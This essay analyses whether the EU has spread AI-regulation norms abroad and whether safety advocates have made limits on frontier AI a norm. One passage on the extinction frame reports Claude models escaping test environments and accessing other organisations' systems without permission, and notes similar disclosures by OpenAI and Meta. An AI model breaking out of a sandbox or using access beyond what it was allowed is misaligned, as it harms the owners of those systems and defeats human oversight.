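The finding of emulation seems too generous. It rests largely on American officials writing about risks and rights in moral terms, which they could have done without EU influence. Mok points out in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* that a 2016 White House report had already stressed fairness, safety and accountability. The EU had no AI strategy at the time. The best direct evidence of EU influence is a 2021 paper in which an American standards agency named the European guidelines as one of three sources for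 its principles. Another source was the AI principles that the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, adopted in May 2019. Harrison infers that the EU shaped those principles too, because its guidelines had appeared a month earlier. But the two groups of experts worked over many of the same months, so either could have influenced the other.

Later events suggest that any persuasion was shallow. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden administration's main order on AI safety. Officials who had come to see the European approach as normal would have been slower to abandon it, although a change of president is a severe test for any norm.

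Coletti and colleagues instead asked how the EU sees itself. They read 20 official European documents on AI from 2018 onwards and coded the stories in them, such as the EU as a defender of liberal values or as a leader in regulation. They found that the EU presents itself as a norm entrepreneur, in deliberate contrast to the United States and China. This is good evidence of the EU's intentions, but it can't show that anyone outside the EU was persuaded. Coletti and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not examine how European institutions put the stories into practice. Feldstein (2023), in *Evaluating Europe’s Push to Enact AI Regulations*, likewise describes an effort to get European priorities reflected in AI governance. His article was published in April 2023, more than a year before the Act took effect, so he could assess the EU's aims and prospects but not the law's results.

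The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights offers slightly better evidence of persuasion. The EU, Britain and the United States signed it in September 2024 under the Council, which is a separate body from the EU. Coletti and colleagues think the convention closely resembles the Act, and access to the European market did not depend on signing it. But these were only signatures, and the treaty leaves each government considerable freedom over how to apply it to private companies.

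The evidence for market pull is also thin. Crum's argument against it is a forecast based on the Act and the industry's structure, not a measurement. Social networks and data flows are hard to divide by country, but a supplier can fairly easily sell one version of a hiring tool in Germany and another in Texas. This seems right for most high-risk products but less so for the largest models, which are very expensive to train twice. Even with those, a company can respond to European rules without applying them elsewhere by keeping a model or feature out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld some new models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation.

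### South Korea, Brazil and Vietnam

The EU's influence is easiest to see in foreign legislation. Yadav (2025), in *The Context and Future of the European Union A.I. Act 2024*, thought the Act could become a template for other states but criticised its rigid categories. Lawmakers elsewhere have largely treated it the same way, as a possible template whose categories are too rigid.

| Country | State of the law | Close to the AI Act | Different |
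|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Passed December 2024, in force since 22 January 2026 | Extra duties in listed areas such as hiring, credit and health, and labels for AI-generated content | No list of banned uses, and fines of at most 30 million won, about $20,000 |
| Brazil | Passed by the Senate in December 2024, with no vote in the lower house by the end of 2025 | Banned uses, duties for high-risk systems, and fines linked to turnover | Payment to copyright holders whose work developers use for training |
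| Vietnam | Passed December 2025, in force since 1 March 2026 | Duties that rise with risk, and prohibited practices | Three risk levels, and a state fund to develop AI |

South Korea in effect adopted the European method of sorting AI by use, but not the European view that some uses are wrong. Its lawmakers merged 19 bills into one whose title puts the development of AI before the establishment of trust. They said they wanted to make the country a leading AI power while reassuring the public. They took the idea of extra duties for sensitive uses, called these uses "high-impact" instead of "high-risk", and left out the bans that Korean civil society groups had wanted. The government also promised companies a grace period of at least a year before it imposed fines.

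Brazil is the best evidence that the EU spreads its norms by persuasion. A commission of jurists prepared the original text, and the bill's stated purposes were to give rights to the people most exposed to AI and predictable rules to companies. Senators went beyond the EU on copyright and put autonomous weapons on the list of banned uses, although the bill exempts systems made solely for national defence. But after political opposition, they removed social media recommendation algorithms from the high-risk list. Vietnam's one-party government has no obvious attachment to the EU's idea of liberal rights, yet it found the EU's scheme of risk levels useful and combined it with industrial policy.

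This selective borrowing fits Crum's account best. Market pull is a weak explanation because foreign governments gain little by copying the Act. Under the GDPR, the Commission can declare another country's privacy law adequate, which lets data move there freely. The AI Act has no equivalent, and a Korean company selling in Europe must meet European rules whatever Korean law requires.

Even so, "learning" may be too strong a word. South Korea and Vietnam brought their laws into force before the EU's high-risk duties applied, so their lawmakers could copy the EU's text but had no results to learn from. The risk-based method has clearly spread. The norm that governments should ban certain uses to protect fundamental rights has spread less, and three countries are far too few to count as a norm cascade.

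### American opposition

At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Crum notes that the United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which China and all EU members supported. In August Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he said discriminated against American companies. Takshashila Institution's *Why EU’s norm startup is struggling* quotes the threat and argues that the EU's earlier success had depended on the reluctant cooperation of the American government and American technology companies.

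Trump named digital taxes and rules on digital services and markets, not the AI Act, so his tariff threat is only indirect evidence about AI. But it suggests that Washington worries more about the EU's market power than its ethical arguments. Governments can ignore an ethical argument, so they rarely threaten tariffs over one, but their companies must follow the EU's rules to reach European customers.

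In Bloomfield's terms, the United States is acting as a norm antipreneur, attacking the new rules as harmful to innovation. American envoys made excuses over land mines, but the Trump administration presents the regulation itself as wrong, which suggests that it does not accept the norm.

### Does the Digital Omnibus weaken the norm?

The EU has since amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. According to National Law Review, the Omnibus delayed the duties for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the duties now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

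The Commission argues that the Omnibus only makes the Act easier to apply. The Omnibus's official title, given in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), refers to "simplification of the implementation" of the rules. The Act leaves much of the technical detail to European standards bodies, which had fallen behind schedule, and companies can hardly prepare to comply before the standards are written. Some of the amendments strengthened the Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that they gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. They also added two bans, which apply from 2 December 2026 according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The bans cover AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, known as "nudification" apps, and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

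Critics think the EU is retreating. Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Policy Pivot* describes regulatory fatigue in Brussels, even among people who had supported strong rules. Its main example is the Commission's decision to drop the AI Liability Directive, a proposal to help people claim compensation for harm. Coletti and colleagues attribute that decision partly to American interests, while Tech Policy Press attributes it to a lack of support within Europe. Both pressures were present. Crum reports that by 2025, complaints from European companies and politicians, together with American pressure, had led the Commission to consider a pause.

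The two readings fit different parts of the law. The EU has strengthened its claim that some uses of AI are unacceptable, and other countries should be more likely to adopt the new bans because they address direct harm to identifiable victims. The delay leaves the content of the duties on hiring, credit and policing largely intact, but for at least sixteen more months those duties will give companies little reason to change their products and foreign lawmakers no results to study. Missing standards are a good reason for one postponement. If the standards are ready by December 2027 and the EU delays again, it will be much harder to argue that only the timetable has changed.

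## Have AI safety advocates made limits on frontier AI a norm?

AI safety advocates have won about half of what they asked for. Their central claim, the frontier-risk norm, is that developers and states should test frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) for catastrophic risks and hold back when those risks are too high. Most of the leading Western companies now test their models and publish safety policies, and the EU and California require this by law. Companies still mostly decide for themselves whether to hold back. The United States and China, the critical states, have agreed to talk about AI incidents but have not agreed to any limits.

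### Who are the entrepreneurs?

The best-known advocates are scientists who helped create the technology, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The Future of Life Institute, which also campaigned on autonomous weapons, specialises in open letters. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, combines research with advocacy. ControlAI briefs legislators, and PauseAI organises volunteers and street protests. Unusually, the group also includes employees and chief executives of AI companies, as if large arms makers had joined the call for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

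In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that this community formed when people interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), the far future and human extinction merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its members recruited through web forums and career advice, and built a body of knowledge through forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried gave them a lot of money, but this funding ended when his exchange went bankrupt that year.

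The AI safety community built its own organizational platforms and used those of companies, universities and policy organizations where people it had trained took jobs. When governments began looking for advice in 2023, many of the people they asked already shared the community's concerns. Critics can fairly argue that agreement within a close-knit group is weaker evidence than it looks, though the group may still be right.

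### What limits do they want?

Advocates broadly agree on testing but disagree about nearly every stronger measure. In September 2025, more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning what AI should never do or be used for. Governments look almost certain to miss that deadline.

Others want to slow development down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, he still described stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable".

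PauseAI wants such a pause. MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) reports that marchers in London demanded a global halt to frontier research. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement is narrower. Its signatories want a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe.

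These advocates are partly what Bloomfield calls competitor entrepreneurs. Their rivalry is a problem for all of them, because a government that wants to do little can adopt the mildest of their proposals and say it has acted.

### From open letters to law

| Date | Step | Who accepted it | What they accepted or asked for | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | More than 30,000 individuals | A six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4 | No |
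| May 2023 | Extinction statement | Hundreds of experts and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Treating extinction from AI as a global priority | No |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | That frontier models could do catastrophic harm | No |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | 16 companies at first | Safety policies, and no model whose risks exceed the company's own limits | No |
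| August 2025 | EU systemic-risk duties | Companies that offer the most powerful models in the EU | Testing, reducing risks, reporting serious incidents | Yes |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Published safety policies, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Yes |
| September 2025 | Red-lines call | More than 200 public figures | An international agreement by the end of 2026 | No |
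| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | More than 100,000 individuals | A conditional ban | No |
| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" letter | More than 1,100 AI company employees | US support for an international effort to pace automated AI development | No |
| September 2026 | White House accord | Six companies and President Trump | Internal controls and outside audits | No |

No leading AI company paused development in 2023. Yet within eight months of the pause letter, the United States and China had both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognized the potential for catastrophic harm from frontier models. That was very quick compared with the talks on autonomous weapons. Signing was easy because the declaration described a danger but imposed no obligations.

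The Seoul commitments went further on paper. Companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below a threshold, but each company sets its own threshold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published safety policies by March 2025. In April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, added that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

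Even so, the duty to test and publish passes Finnemore and Sikkink's test of justification. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the safety documentation only weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians then signed a PauseAI letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promise. Google answered that it was keeping its commitments, rather than arguing that a voluntary promise left it free to publish when it liked.

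European law now addresses many of the same issues. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that fail to do so. A voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still binds it. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, by criteria they write themselves.

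California's legislators tried to go further but had to settle for a weaker law. In 2024 they passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the duties to publish and report but dropped the prohibition. The law relies more on the threat of embarrassment than on fines, which are capped at $1 million per violation. By comparison, Anthropic, which supported the bill, raised $81 billion in its stock market debut in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

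### Where do the United States and China stand?

The Trump administration accepts some of the testing norm but rejects legal limits. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let a Commerce Department centre evaluate early versions of their models before release, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls during training and use, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

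This looks like what Bloomfield calls creative resistance. The administration attacks European digital rules outright, but in this case it adopted the advocates' vocabulary and kept the government out of enforcement. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Two months later, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, found no new laws and no real enforcement.

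Advocates inside AI companies may also be poor messengers. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reports that people in Washington are losing patience with AI leaders and see them as a political liability.

China's position is less clear. Seventeen Chinese companies signed their own safety commitments in December 2024, and Xi Jinping has said that AI must develop under human control, whereas Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it threatens humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The two leaders met in Washington in September 2026. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that they agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue due in November, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives much the same account from the Chinese side.

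A channel for incidents is useful, but two governments can run one without agreeing that anybody should hold back. Each can also cite the other as a reason not to hold back. Amodei, who wants a slower pace, still argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The critical-state hypothesis fits the case of restraint fairly well. Testing spread without much help from either government because one company can test alone, whereas restraint loses much of its point if the other side continues.

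### Does the extinction frame work?

Finnemore and Sikkink's emphasis on innocent victims and short causal chains suggests that the risk of extinction is a poor basis for a norm. Extinction would kill everybody, including those responsible, and the chain from training a model to human extinction involves events that nobody has seen. *From catastrophic to concrete*, a paper co-authored with the Seismic Foundation, adds that people avoid thinking about their own death, misjudge exponential growth, and see no connection between extinction scenarios and their own lives.

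The most direct evidence comes from Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements. In March 2026 it ran a randomised, pre-registered trial in which 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI, and it measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. These scores appear to be relative to the top message, not percentages of people willing to act. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

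The bottom of this ranking fits the theory better than the top. Environmental damage came first, although it usually hurts people slowly and through many steps. People were moved by harm that is happening now, concern for others, and anger, which was the only emotion that predicted action. People need somebody to blame in order to be angry, and framing AI as a danger to the whole species makes it hard to say who has wronged whom.

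Yet a ControlAI team of three, warning of extinction, persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to support AI safety measures publicly. The two results are compatible because the trial measured what moves ordinary people, while ControlAI asked politicians directly for a public statement. Politicians are used to weighing unlikely disasters, and were probably impressed that Nobel laureates and the AI companies' own chief executives had endorsed the warning.

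Finnemore and Sikkink's norm entrepreneurs mostly need to persuade states, so a frame that doesn't move the public can still succeed. But if voters aren't angry, a politician who signs a statement and then does nothing has little to fear from them. At its London march in February 2026, PauseAI complained that Britain had produced no new legislation on AI safety, not even a consultation.

Recent incidents may give campaigners a shorter causal chain. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents. The White House accord asks companies to ensure that their models don't hack systems in unintended ways. An organisation whose systems a model has broken into is an identifiable victim, though nobody has been physically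 injured.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Researchers who study bias, surveillance and working conditions in AI have long objected that warnings about future AI distract from present harms. After an open letter in 2023 called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that it focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored the people AI companies were already harming.

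Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Participants who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence that the public can hold both concerns at once. It is weaker evidence about grants, legislators' time and summit agendas, where one subject can more easily displace another, so the objection still has some force there.

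Campaigners have started working together. PauseAI organised its London march with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with existing harms, and the marchers demanded binding citizens' assemblies as well as a global pause. About 300 people came. The organisers called the march the largest protest yet devoted to the risks of AI, which suggests that the movement is far from having mass support.

### Are the companies protecting themselves?

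Sacks thinks so. When Amodei published his first essay, Sacks replied that the leading companies were free to slow down whenever they liked. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he objected to their wish for an approval process and for relief from competition law "so you can form a cartel". Sacks would rather let product liability and the market discipline the companies. He dismissed the November proposals as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the firms they are supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that compliance is a fixed cost, which a large company with one family of models can absorb but the makers of many small custom models can't.

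Those proposals were mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators inside the companies, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one, and government power to block training or release. They might well entrench the leading companies if Congress applied them to every AI company. SB 53 and the EU's systemic-risk duties avoid most of this problem because they apply only above high thresholds of computing power. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). A company seeking comfortable rules would be unlikely to ask for this, since large firms usually prefer one national standard to fifty. VandeHei and Allen add that small models carry risks too, especially those that anyone can download and modify.

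David Karpf, a scholar of political communication, makes a better version of the objection in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation. He also rejects the comparison between outside evaluators and bank regulators, because bank regulators have an effect through the government's power to impose serious penalties. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, likewise wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

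People can be both self-interested and sincere, as the suffragists showed. The charge of regulatory capture is a good reason for legislators to write the rules themselves, but it does little to justify having no rules unless liability alone would be enough. Liability would fall short after a large enough catastrophe because a company couldn't compensate the victims.

### Can companies adopt a norm?

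The theory is about states, but only a handful of companies can train a frontier model. If all of them followed the norm, it would achieve much of its aim without a treaty. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" that works much like socialization during a norm cascade. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, recruits choose the company because of it, and Amodei asks them to tell the employers they turned down why. Rivals then take an interest in the practice.

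Safety policies spread in roughly this way. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But such a policy puts little burden on a company and helps it recruit. The same mechanism should be much weaker for a practice that puts a company behind its rivals. The idea of a tipping point also means little with so few companies, since two might be a third of the total and one determined holdout could undo the result.

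Anthropic is a test case. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he says that the company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects such as alignment.

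One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether this was "safety-washing", since a company that had just finished pretraining other models might have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't easily tell, but the transfer of staff suggests that the company did give something up. ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, so investors don't seem to have minded.

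The decision gives a mixed result on the test of justification. Amodei explained why Anthropic was not stopping altogether, and added that it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. So he at least seems to accept that a developer who carries on owes the public a reason. But he also had to explain the delay itself, and to insist that six weeks was "very substantial" in such a close race. If restraint were already normal, the companies that kept training would be the ones that had to justify themselves. In statements from that week collected by VandeHei and Allen, leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft called for shared limits, a global pact and regulation, but none of those quoted explained why their own company had not delayed its next model. Amodei doubts that setting an example will be enough, and wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance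 is to mandate it in law".
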